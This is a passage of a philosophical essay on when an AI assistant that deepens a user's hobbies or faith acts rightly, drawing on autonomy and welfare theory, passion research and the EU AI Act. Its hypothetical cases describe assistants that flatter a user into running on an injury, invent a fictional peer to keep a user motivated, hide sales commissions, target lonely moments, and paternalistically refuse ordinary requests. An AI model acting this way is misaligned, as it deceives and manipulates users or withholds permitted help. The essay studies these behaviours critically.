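Reflection can mislead in the other direction too. Christman discusses Jude, in Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but, because he is married, tells himself that he feels only friendly concern. His considered judgment is further from the truth than his jealousy. Colin might similarly feel embarrassed at how much a chatbot had cheered him on, disown his running as a result, and then miss it badly.

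Asking can also do harm. Christman imagines a woman who comes down to breakfast and announces that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shaken. A monthly prompt asking Colin whether running is truly his could weaken his attachment to a good hobby, so such checks should be rare.

### Keeping a way out

A third repair relies less on the person's own judgment of the commitment and requires that they could still give it up. Dworkin moved towards this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later held that autonomy requires some ability to alter one's preferences and act on the change. Christman likewise says that people must be able to change the traits they feel alienated from.

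Some of the deepest commitments seem to fail the test of whether a person can give them up. A mother may be unable to bring herself to abandon her child, and Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity and regards it as the surest sign of what a person cares about. If he is right, the test would count against the commitments that are most fully a person's own.

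I would not take the rule that far. It is enough to look at why leaving is hard. If Ruth can't imagine giving up running because she would lose the early mornings by the river, the difficulty comes from something she values in running. Colin's difficulty comes from a side bet, not from running itself, if he can't take a day off because the counter would return to zero.

### The case for letting people change

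All these repairs make change somewhat suspect, but people often try to come to care about new things. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music and doesn't yet. She can't fully explain what is good about it, since she is taking the class to learn that. Callard says that such people act on proleptic reasons, which point towards a value they only partly grasp. In the meantime, they may rely on cruder motives, such as wanting a good grade or a teacher's approval.

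On this view the later self understands the value better, so the earlier self is the wrong one to ask for a verdict. Callard's account also gives the most generous reading of Colin's streak, as a prop that may keep him running until he discovers what runners enjoy. But an aspirant has to work at seeing the value, and the prop should matter less as she succeeds. If Colin needs the streak counter more in month twelve than he did in month two, he doesn't fit Callard's description well.

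L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why advance consent is so limited. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have known otherwise and also change what they care about most. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, a person's friends have all become vampires, and they say that they love it and that no one can understand it without trying it. The person can't rely on imagining how it would feel, and the friends' enthusiasm may only show what being a vampire does to people. The usual advice to weigh each outcome's value by its probability doesn't help when people can't assign the values. Paul suggests that they can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

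A beginner's running plan is a much less dramatic change, and Colin could have learned a good deal about it by talking to runners. Religious conversion or a life of political activism comes closer. Paul's proposal also requires a choice, and a user whose assistant leads them into a new life through two hundred small suggestions may never get the chance to decide whether they want to find out what it is like.

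Commitment may even create new reasons. Ruth Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can give themselves a new reason to favour one option by putting their will behind it. Joseph Raz holds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the goals people adopt shape what they have reason to do, provided the goals are worthwhile. If running and swimming suit someone equally well, their decision to be a runner can be a good reason to run today. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy because the reason comes from their choice rather than from what they have already put into running.

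On Chang's view, commitment adds reasons where the others have run out, so it can't cancel the reason that a painful shin gives Colin to rest. The new reasons also depend on an act of his own will. He decided to take up running, but he may never have decided to run daily. If the target simply rose each time he met it, he has a strong habit and perhaps no commitment in Chang's sense.

### When a score replaces the aim

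C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how a person can lose a commitment while seeming to deepen it. The person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and begin to use that version to decide what to do. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, or join Twitter to talk to people and end up chasing likes.

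Nguyen's main complaint is that people outsource their values in this way. Working out what running is for in your own life is a large part of making it yours, and you can't get that from a counter that is the same for everyone. The simplified goal is attractive because it is clear, and clarity helps motivate people. Games also offer the pleasure of a clear goal, but players can usually stop caring about the points when the game ends.

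Colin's streak records whether he ran, but not whether he enjoyed it, whether he ran with anyone or how his shin felt. If he started running to feel better and now runs through pain to keep the streak going, the streak has captured his value. Yet he may endorse it wholeheartedly, and he may read the whole log without discomfort, because the counter was visible from the start. A commitment produced by value capture can therefore pass both Frankfurt's test and Christman's.

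Capture can also look like aspiration, since both may begin with a crude goal. But an aspirant comes to see more in the activity than she could at first, while a captured person comes to see less. After a year, Ruth might talk about pacing, weather and the odd calm she feels in the fourth mile. If Colin can say only that he is on day 200, the assistant has probably deepened his attachment to the streak more than to running.

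### Questions for a user or a transcript

The table turns each theory into a question about Colin. He would answer some of the questions, and someone reading the transcript would answer the others.

| Theory | Question | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | If your enthusiasm faded, would you want it back? | "No, I'd be relieved", or he has never cared either way |
| History (Christman) | Now that you've read the whole log and the facts it left out, do you still want to be this kind of runner? | "No, I want to be rid of it"; anger at the assistant alone is not a failure |
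| Bypassing (Mele and others) | In the transcript, what came just before each big increase? | Mostly pressure that worked whatever he thought of it; for Mele's own condition, a sudden reversal he never agreed to |
| Relational | Who decides how far you run, and what else do you enjoy? | "I just ask it", and "nothing, really" |
| Ability to change (Dworkin's later view) | If you found a good reason to cut back, could you? | "No, I couldn't" |
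| Aspiration (Callard) | What do you see in running that you didn't see a year ago? | Nothing, and he relies on the streak more than before |
| Commitment as a source of reasons (Chang) | When did you decide to run every day? | "I never did, it just went up" |
| Value capture (Nguyen) | Would you enjoy a run that didn't count? | "There'd be no point" |

Someone other than the assistant should ask the questions, preferably not in the week of a race, because what people say about running just after a marathon is unreliable. A reader can also check some of the answers against the transcript. If Colin says that he sets his own distances, the reader can count how many of the increases he proposed.

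The theories sometimes disagree about the same answer. Suppose a user who has become devout over a year of talking to an assistant says, "I couldn't give up my faith, and I wouldn't want to be able to." Frankfurt would take this as strong evidence that the faith is hers, but under Dworkin's later view it counts as a failure. The most useful next question is what she thinks would happen if she gave up her faith. She might say she would lose what makes sense of her life, or that she would let the assistant down.

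## Tests of whether the user is better off

A commitment can be entirely a person's own and still make their life worse. Colin might love running wholeheartedly, know exactly how he came to love it, and end up with ruined knees and few friends. Many people care most about whether Colin ends up better or worse off, and would thank or blame the assistant accordingly, however it had encouraged him.

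### Three theories of welfare

A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonism holds that welfare is pleasure minus suffering. Preference theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

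These theories often agree on whether a deeper commitment makes someone better off. If Ruth enjoys her runs, wanted to get fit and is now healthier, she is better off on all three. They disagree when a commitment brings one kind of good and takes away another.

| Case | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin enjoys every run and wants nothing else, but has drifted away from his friends | Better off, if he enjoys his days more than he otherwise would have | Better off by his present wishes | Worse off, if the lost friendships matter more than his fitness and skill |
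| A runner trains miserably for two years to break a club record, and breaks it | Worse off, unless the record brings her enough joy later | Better off, if she wanted the record more than two pleasant years | Better off in achievement, perhaps worse off in health or friendship |
| A man is thrilled with his bad novel because an assistant keeps calling it brilliant | Better off while he believes it | Worse off, if he wanted to write a good novel and not just to feel that he had | Little achievement, though he may have learned something about writing |

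A hedonist can still worry about Colin's narrowed life. Colin doesn't miss the dinners, but he might have enjoyed them more than the runs that replaced them. Most of his pleasure also now depends on running, so a bad injury could take it away. An objective-list theorist would say that losing his friends is bad for Colin even if he never gets injured or feels lonely.

Critics find it presumptuous to put friendship on everyone's list of goods, because doing so implies that a contented hermit is badly off. Objective-list theorists often reply with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. But this doesn't show that friendship belongs on everyone's list.

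Preference theories that total up satisfied desires can count a user as better off merely because an assistant strengthened a desire and then helped to satisfy it. Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but every morning you will badly want another dose, and he will always supply one. If welfare were just a total of satisfied desires, you should accept. Colin's running streak would make him better off by the same calculation. Suppose he began with a wish to run of strength 2, satisfied three days a week, and now has one of strength 8, satisfied every day. His weekly total has risen from 6 to 56, even if he enjoys running no more than before. Parfit's remedy is to count people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Colin would compare a life with the streak to a life with fewer runs and more dinners, and say which he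 prefers.

### What happens to people with each kind of passion

Psychologists can't measure welfare without taking some view of what it is. In *The role of passion in sustainable psychological well-being*, Vallerand distinguishes happiness with one's life from self-realisation, and notes that a person may suffer while trying to reach their potential. Most of the evidence concerns happiness, which best fits a hedonist view of welfare.

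Vallerand and colleagues followed 205 college football players in Quebec from August to November. Harmonious passion, the kind a person can control, predicted an increase in positive emotion in the players' lives generally (0.36). Obsessive passion, the kind a person feels driven by, predicted an increase in negative emotion (0.19). Each number is how many standard deviations higher the emotion was expected to be in November for players who scored one standard deviation higher on that passion, after adjusting for their emotion in August and their other motives.

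In a study of 59 cyclists, the 17 who were still riding in February had averaged 4.47 out of 7 on obsessive passion the previous August, compared with 2.83 for the others. The groups barely differed in harmonious passion (5.76 and 5.47) or in weekly hours of summer riding (9.7 and 9.6). Passion scores correctly classified 46 of the 59, but guessing that nobody rode in winter would have been right for 42.

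Vallerand and colleagues call winter cycling in Montreal ill-advised because the city gets about two metres of snow in a winter, but they didn't report whether the riders crashed or enjoyed the riding. Some may have loved the empty streets, or had no other way to get to work. We therefore can't tell from the study whether persisting made anyone worse off.

Their casino study has clearer evidence of harm. Of 146 gamblers, 75 had just asked the Montreal Casino to bar them for at least a year. They averaged 5.12 on obsessive passion for gambling, compared with 2.93 for the other regulars, and the two groups did not differ significantly in harmonious passion. The people who asked for the ban had themselves decided that gambling was bad for them. However, they rated their earlier passion from memory just after deciding this, so they may have remembered it as more compulsive than it was.

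*The psychology of passion* (Curran, Hill and colleagues, 2015) combined 94 studies of sport, work, education and other activities. The table shows the correlation of each kind of passion with several outcomes, after allowing for the other kind. An asterisk marks a correlation that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | Theory it bears on most | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
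|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | Pleasure | .35 | .03* |
| Negative emotion | Pleasure | −.12 | .25 |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfied preferences | .39 | −.05* |
| Conflict with the rest of life | Objective goods | −.24 | .37 |
| Measured performance | Objective goods | .06* | .07* |

Harmonious passion looks good for people on most of these measures. People with more obsessive passion tend to have more bad feelings and conflict, but they are not clearly less satisfied with their lives. The results also don't support the idea that people must be obsessive to excel. Even in sport, the arts and leisure, the correlation between obsessive passion and performance was only .13, which could easily have arisen by chance.

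Adjusting for the other passion makes obsessive passion look worse. Without the adjustment, people with more obsessive passion had somewhat more positive emotion (.18) as well as more negative emotion (.25). The adjusted figures describe the compulsion by itself, so the unadjusted ones probably describe Colin better, because he seems both to enjoy running and to feel driven to do it.

*Passion at Work* (Pollack, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a newer meta-analysis of 106 samples, found similarly mixed results for paid work. Obsessive passion correlated with positive emotion (.30), negative emotion (.15) and burnout (.46), but not significantly with life satisfaction or performance. Pollack and colleagues conclude that obsessive passion isn't always bad and that researchers should look for the conditions that make it bad.

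One such condition may be how strong the passion is overall. Horwood (2021) followed school principals and found that obsessive passion had undesirable effects over time only when their general passion for the job was high. If running works like this, deepening Colin's commitment could make his existing compulsion more harmful. It may not, because a principal can't leave the job as easily as Colin can stop running.

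Vallerand and Robichaud (2024) found that the happiest people tended to have harmonious passions in several areas, such as their studies, a hobby, a relationship and friendships. They also cite earlier research that found higher well-being among people with two harmonious passions than among people with one. *The Dual Effects of Passion on Leisure Wellbeing* (2023) found that people with more obsessive passion had less varied leisure. Less variety was associated with less satisfying leisure among younger people, but not significantly among older people. An assistant that encourages Colin's running therefore has some reason to ask what else he enjoys.

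How much someone runs is a poor guide to whether it harms them. *Exercise addiction* (2026), a review, says exercise can do more harm than good when a person does so much that they lose control. In PsyPost's *Exercise addiction researchers warn against pathologizing healthy dedication to sports and fitness*, the researcher Demetrovics says the key difference is whether someone chooses to exercise or feels compelled to. On this view, Ruth's daily training needn't worry anyone.

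### What the studies cannot show

Most of these studies compare passionate people with other passionate people. A harmonious passion might be better than an obsessive one but no better than a mild interest. To know whether Colin's deeper commitment has made him better off, we would have to compare him with a similar person who kept jogging twice a week.

The studies also provide little evidence about cause. Curran and colleagues analysed 1,308 correlations, 1,282 of which came from measurements taken at a single time. Unhappy people may cling to a hobby, as Lalande and colleagues proposed, and people with pleasant lives may find it easier to keep a hobby from interfering with the rest of their lives.

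Following people for longer helps only partly. Vallerand and Robichaud describe a study in which researchers measured people's passion for exercise, asked five weeks later how they had felt during a session, and measured their well-being again three weeks after that. Obsessive passion predicted a fall in life satisfaction, while harmonious passion predicted good feelings during exercise, which in turn predicted a rise. This is the closest evidence to Colin's case, but something else, such as trouble at home, could have caused both the obsessive passion and the fall in life satisfaction. In *Harmonious Passion Not, But Obsessive Passion and Relationship Dissatisfaction Predicts* (2026), obsessive passion for work predicted later work addiction through the work addiction people already had at the start, so it is hard to tell which came first.

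Experiments would give stronger evidence, but passion is hard to change. Researchers have asked students to write about a time when they couldn't control their urge to do their favourite activity, and this affected how they said they studied. As with Lalande and colleagues' writing task, the effect may have been brief. *When Passion Does Not Change, but Emotions Do* reports a social media programme for exercisers that changed their emotions but not their passion.

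Some of the measures also overlap. The scale for obsessive passion includes "I am emotionally dependent on this activity", so its high correlation with dependence (.56) comes partly from measuring the same thing twice. Curran and colleagues found few signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, but a single research group had produced 46 percent of the studies. Independent teams using other scales might find something different.

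### When the earlier and later person disagree

Even with perfect data about Colin's year, an evaluator would still have to choose a standard for judging whether he is better off. In week one he would have hated to give up his dinners, and by month twelve he would hate to give up his runs, so he could judge the same life differently at each time.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people should combine the values of their past, present and future selves. He had been deciding whether to adopt a child, a choice that might change what he cared about. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, compares a person in this position to a corporate body whose members have different values. Each self scores the possible outcomes, and the person takes a weighted average. For two selves, the value of an outcome o is

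V(o) = w × u₁(o) + (1 − w) × u₂(o)

where u₁ is the earlier self's score, u₂ is the later self's score and w is the weight of the earlier self. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for two lives Colin might lead.

| Life | Colin in week one | Colin in month twelve | Value if w = 0.5 | Value if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily running, few dinners | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Casual running, many dinners | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

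With equal weights, the assistant has made Colin better off, but if the earlier self's weight, w, is above 5/9 (about 0.56), it has made him worse off. We can't tell from anything in Colin's life whether the correct weight is above or below 5/9.

Choosing which selves to include can matter even more. The Colin of month twelve exists only because he became a daily runner. If he had stayed a casual one, a different later Colin would have lived that life and might have scored it 8. If we weight the early Colin's score by w and the score of the later Colin who would live each life by 1 − w, casual running gets 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w, and daily running gets 9 − 6w. Casual running now wins when w is above 0.2.

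The method also assumes that a 9 means the same to both selves. Colin may have learned from a year among runners to call things "amazing" that he used to call "nice".

Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to setting the weights, and any simple rule has problems when an assistant can change its user. Weighting each self by how long it lasts favours the later Colin, who may live for decades. An assistant could then justify almost any lasting change by producing it early. Discounting a later self produced by manipulation would require us to know whether the influence was manipulative before we measured welfare, so we could no longer use the welfare test alone to settle that question.

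### Adaptive preferences

People also come to want less when their options are limited. The philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference that adjusts in this way, without the person noticing, an adaptive preference. His model is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use the idea to criticise measuring welfare by satisfaction. A woman who has never been allowed to go to school may say she doesn't want an education, but she may be worse off without one even if she is content.

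In a milder case, Colin might turn down dinners because he has to be up at five, his friends might stop asking, and he might eventually decide that he never liked those evenings much. On a preference theory, missing them is then no longer a loss. Inviting him again would be a useful test. If he is delighted to go, he had probably talked himself out of wanting what he couldn't have. If he goes and is bored, his tastes may just have changed.

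We should be slow to diagnose this in others. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love wheelchair racing has also adapted to fewer options, and it would be insulting to discount her happiness. Elster distinguishes adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from deliberately shaping one's own wants, which can be a sensible response to a real limit. In Colin's case, it also matters that the running itself closed off the option, and that he could have kept it open by keeping one evening a week free.

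### Whether the outcome can decide

Even if we could solve all these problems and say for certain that a user was better off, the assistant might still have done something wrong. For example, an inactive man with high blood pressure asks an assistant to help him get fit. The assistant invents another beginner called Sam, and tells the man that Sam reads his reports and will give up if the man does. The man keeps running for Sam's sake, gets healthy and makes real friends at a club. Then he learns that Sam never existed. He may be glad that he runs and still say that the assistant had no right to do this to him.

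Someone who thinks welfare is all that matters could reply that policies matter more than single cases. An assistant that lies whenever it expects to help will sometimes be mistaken. If the lie adds 10 points of welfare for each of seven users in ten and takes 30 points from each of the other three, the total is 70 − 90 = −20. Users who hear about such lies may also stop trusting honest advice. These are good reasons for a developer to forbid lying. But on this account, whether the lie is wrong depends on how often the assistant is mistaken, and the man isn't complaining that it might have been mistaken about him.

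Another reply is to put autonomy on the list of objective goods, so that a victim of manipulation always loses something. This explains the man's complaint, but a large enough gain in health could then outweigh the loss, and he would have nothing to object to. The dispute is over whether someone can wrong a person without making them worse off. Most people seem to think so in other cases. A stranger who lets himself into your house while you are away, sleeps in your bed and leaves it spotless has wronged you, even if you never find out.

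The outcome test can also wrongly class honest help as manipulation. Ruth's assistant might tell her plainly about the risks of training for a 100 km race, and she might decide to do it and lose two years to injury. She is worse off, but the assistant gave her the help she wanted and hid nothing. Some commitments aren't meant to benefit the person who has them. A nurse who volunteers in a war zone, or an activist who gives up a good salary, may expect to be less happy and do it anyway. A rule against leaving users worse off would forbid an assistant from helping either of them.

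Blame still depends partly on what harm a helper could have foreseen. An assistant that keeps raising Colin's target after he reports shin pain is at fault even if he recovers, because it risked his health without telling him. But no one should blame Ruth's assistant for an injury that followed from sound advice. If an assistant has manipulated someone, the harm also affects how serious the wrong is and what the company owes that person.

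### The objection from paternalism

Judging users' welfare risks paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do or not do something. An assistant that refused to plan Ruth's sixth run of the week because it thought her life was getting narrow would be replacing her judgment with its own or its developer's. It would also be applying the same idea of a balanced life to monks, chess players and new parents.

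An assistant that warned everyone in the upper half for obsessive passion would often be wrong, too. The unadjusted correlation between obsessive passion and conflict with the rest of life is .32. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the people warned would also be in the upper half for conflict, and the other 40 percent would have less conflict than average. The assistant would also have to guess users' passion scores from what they typed.

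These are strong reasons against refusing to help, but much weaker reasons against giving people information. Mill himself allowed seizing a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Giving Colin the injury figures is far gentler than seizing him, and it leaves the choice to him. Dropping the nightly streak reminder doesn't restrict him either, since he can run just as far without it.

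The harder cases concern choices that a developer can't avoid making, such as whether a plan includes two rest days by default. Defenders of nudges, which steer people without removing any options, say that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that a nudge may lead to an experience that changes someone's values, and the person may then approve of the nudge only because it changed them. Pettigrew has tried to fix this flaw with an alternative test based on his method of combining selves, so his test also depends on the weights given to each self.

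Users can avoid part of this problem by saying in advance when they want someone to step in, as the gamblers in Montreal did. Ruth could ask her assistant in the first week to object if she ran more than five days a week. If it objected a year later, it would be reminding her of her own judgment, not imposing the company's. She should still be able to overrule it.

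## How the tests and written rules decide particular cases

Ruth can set a rule for her own assistant, but most users never will. They depend on rules that developers and legislators have written, and those rules rarely mention hobbies or religion. The rules quickly settle some cases in which an assistant deepens a user's commitments, and leave others to the judgment of whoever applies them.

### What the rules require

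Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the character it wants Claude to have. The document is the "final authority" on those aims, though Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, because a model can follow a rule rigidly even where doing so defeats the rule's purpose. It accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and it favours clear rules where mistakes would be most serious. Claude would therefore have to judge whether a harder target in an ordinary hobby serves the user. A user who feels misled may find it hard to identify a rule that Claude broke.

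On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

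The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the most relevant passage of OpenAI's Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI writes that a model lets people down if it "optimizes for immediate approval", but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may point out that a harder choice would better serve the user's "deeper commitments", and should then leave the decision to the user. This advice is hard to apply to Colin because his deepest commitment may now be to his streak, which the assistant helped to strengthen. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on cases like this.

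A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The table shows what someone would have to establish under the two bans on manipulation and exploitation, and also includes the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025.

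| Rule | What the system or business does | Effect on the person | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Distorts behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
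| Unfair commercial practices directive | Misleads consumers or treats them aggressively | Is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction | No threshold of significant harm |

Neither ban requires proof that anyone intended to manipulate. The Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval during training. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. Whether a ban applies thus depends on what the system did and what the company did to prevent harm, and no one has to settle the philosophical dispute about whether a machine can have intentions.

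Article 5(1)(a) also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. That decision can be narrower than the hobby, so a company may not be protected even though, in most cases of deepening, the user already wanted to run or collect. Colin would have run this year anyway, but he might not have run on Tuesday with a sore shin.

The guidelines are not binding. The Commission says in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. All the users in the five invented cases below live in the EU, though the collector's sums are in dollars.

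### A guitarist who asks for harder pieces

Owen has played classical guitar for two years. He has learned Francisco Tárrega's *Lágrima* and asks for something harder. The assistant suggests two more pieces by Tárrega and explains what he would learn from each. It warns him that one of them, *Recuerdos de la Alhambra*, depends on tremolo, a rapid repetition of one note that takes many players months to learn. Owen chooses it anyway. He practises for an hour a day, enjoys it and still sees his friends.

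This case passes all three kinds of test. Owen asked for the suggestion, and the warning gave him a reason to refuse it. He can say what he loves in the music, and his life seems better for it. The assistant was also faithful to what he wanted, as the Model Spec requires. It gave only relevant and accurate information, which the Commission treats as lawful persuasion under EU law.

The verdict would change if Owen had mentioned a painful wrist and the assistant had suggested the tremolo piece without commenting on the wrist. It might also change if, unknown to Owen, the company had found that people who struggle with a piece open the app more often, and had trained the assistant to suggest pieces slightly too hard for them. On some accounts of manipulation, the company would then be at fault for the suggestion, even if Owen enjoyed the piece.

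The assistant could still improve by suggesting that Owen stay at the level of *Lágrima* for a while, learning ten more pieces and playing them well for other people. If every suggestion is harder than the last, he may come to think that difficulty is the only kind of progress. But he asked for something harder, and an offer of easier music can sound like doubt about his ability, so mentioning it once, when he finishes a piece, is probably enough.

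### A runner praised through an injury

In month twelve, Colin writes that his shin hurts in one spot and that he is thinking of taking a few days off. The assistant replies that running 200 days in a row shows real character and that champions learn to run through discomfort. He runs that evening and for the next two weeks. A doctor then finds a stress fracture, a small crack in the bone.

The influence fails the test because the assistant praised Colin when he needed to hear about the risk. The commitment looks doubtful too, because he was ready to rest until the assistant linked rest to weak character. He is also clearly worse off. Under the Model Spec, the reply counts as one that wins immediate approval and ignores foreseeable consequences.

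The Commission describes a similar case in which a well-being chatbot meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If this could be expected to cause a heart attack or another serious health problem, Article 5(1)(a) would prohibit the system, even if the provider never intended any of this.

Colin's injury is less serious than a heart attack. The Commission says that bruises and temporary discomfort are not significant harm, while a sufficiently serious effect on someone's health is. A fracture that heals in two months falls between the two. The Commission also considers how many people a system affects and whether harm builds up, so a regulator might take little interest in one stress fracture but great interest in 5,000. The company's best defence would be evidence that it had tested how the assistant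 responds to reports of pain and had fixed the problems it found.

If Colin had said that a physiotherapist had examined his shin and cleared him to run, the same praise would be much less objectionable. It might still be poor coaching, because it implies that taking a rest day is a failure of character.

A better assistant would pause the streak and recommend rest, but not for every ache. If one ache in ten was serious and it recommended a week off each time, runners would lose nine weeks of training to harmless aches for each injury it caught, and some would stop mentioning aches. It could instead ask Colin whether the pain is in one spot and whether it continues at rest, and send him to a doctor if so. Answering takes ten seconds, though he may not want to do it before every run.

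### A collector whose spending grows tenfold

Helen collects jazz records. Her free income, what is left after tax, rent, food and bills, is $1,500 a month. Her assistant recommends records from shops that pay the company 8 percent of each sale. The commission appears in the terms of service but never in the chat. The assistant states every price correctly but never tells her how much she has spent that month. The table shows five months of her year.

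| Month | Suggestions | Records bought | Share accepted | Spending | Share of free income | Company's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | $60 | 4% | $4.80 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% | $90 | 6% | $7.20 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% | $170 | 11% | $13.60 |
| 9 | 14 | 7 | 50% | $320 | 21% | $25.60 |
| 12 | 20 | 12 | 60% | $600 | 40% | $48.00 |

Helen did not move on to more expensive records. The average price fell from $60 to $50, or to five sixths of what it was. The assistant made five times as many suggestions, and she accepted 2.4 times as large a share of them:

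5 × 2.4 × 5/6 = 10

Helen decides whether to buy a record, but the company decides how often to suggest one. If it had still made four suggestions in month twelve, and she had accepted 60 percent of them at $50 each, she would have spent about $120. That estimate may be too low, because people may accept a larger share of suggestions when they get only a few well-chosen ones. Still, it shows that the company's decision to suggest more records could account for much of the rise in her spending.

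Her growing acceptance is harder to interpret. The assistant may have learned her taste, in which case a higher share is a sign of good service, or she may have got into the habit of saying yes. It would help to know whether she plays the records. Suppose she plays nearly all of them and can explain why she prefers one recording of a tune to another. She has no debts, but has stopped saving for a trip to New Orleans that she used to talk about.

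On these facts, the influence fails because Helen doesn't know that the company earns money from her choices. Her love of jazz seems to be her own. Whether she is better off is unclear and depends on how much she still wants the trip. The next table changes one fact at a time.

| Fact changed | Influence | Commitment | Welfare | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails, because the chat hides the commission | Her own | Unclear | Probably not prohibited |
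| The chat states the commission beside each record | Mostly passes | Her own | Unclear | Probably not prohibited |
| Her free income is $6,000 a month | Fails | Her own | Probably no worse off, since she spends 10% | Probably not prohibited |
| She asked for 20 suggestions a month | Fails, but less badly | Her own | Unclear | Probably not prohibited |
| Half of the records stay in their wrapping | Fails | Doubtful, since she may be attached to buying | Probably worse off | Probably not prohibited |
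| She buys on a credit card that she can't pay off | Fails | Her own, if she would still buy after seeing the debt | Worse off | Possibly prohibited |
| The assistant saves its suggestions for evenings when she says she is lonely | Fails badly | Doubtful | Unclear | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely |

Disclosing the commission would make the company's influence on her more acceptable, but it wouldn't protect her savings unless she bought less as a result. With a higher income, she could easily afford the records, but the company would still be hiding the commission, which she would want to know about when weighing its advice.

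The credit card matters most in law because it makes serious financial harm plausible. If Helen borrowed $600 a month for a year at 20 percent annual interest and repaid nothing, she would owe about $7,900. The AI Act sets no sum at which financial harm becomes significant. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how it accumulates, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. A debt larger than five months of Helen's free income might qualify. Someone would still have to show that the company used a manipulative or deceptive technique and that this caused the spending.

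Timing the suggestions to her lonely evenings resembles an example of manipulation in the guidelines, in which a system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, but the Commission says a system that exploits loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

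Consumer law may give Helen a stronger complaint than the AI Act, because she wouldn't have to show significant harm. The Commission adds that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that distorts decisions. Following such laws would also help the company under the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with the EU's data protection and online services laws can help a company show that it complies with the two bans.

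The simplest improvements are to state the commission beside each record, let Helen choose how many suggestions she gets and show her a total once a month. A warning with every suggestion would interrupt her 20 times in month twelve, and she would soon stop reading the warnings. Asking whether she can afford a record would be condescending, especially if her income is $6,000. A monthly total gives her the same information without implying that she is careless. The company has a reason to leave the total out, because its commission would fall from $48 to $9.60 if her spending fell to $120.

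### A convert who wants stricter practice

Simon joined an Orthodox Christian church eight months ago. Its members avoid meat and dairy on many days of the year, and he wants to do more. He asks the assistant how monks fast, then asks for a plan to live that way, and the assistant writes one. Three months later he prays before dawn, eats once a day during fasts and rarely sees his old friends. He is often tired, and says his life has never meant so much to him.

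How we should judge the assistant's influence depends on what it left out. Simon asked about monks, so an account of monastic fasting was the right answer. But Orthodox practice also makes exceptions for illness, and many priests advise new members to start gently. If the assistant left this out when it wrote the plan, it made the same kind of omission as Colin's assistant, which left out injuries. A secular lecture on nutrition would have filled the gap less well, because Simon wants to know what his own tradition recommends.

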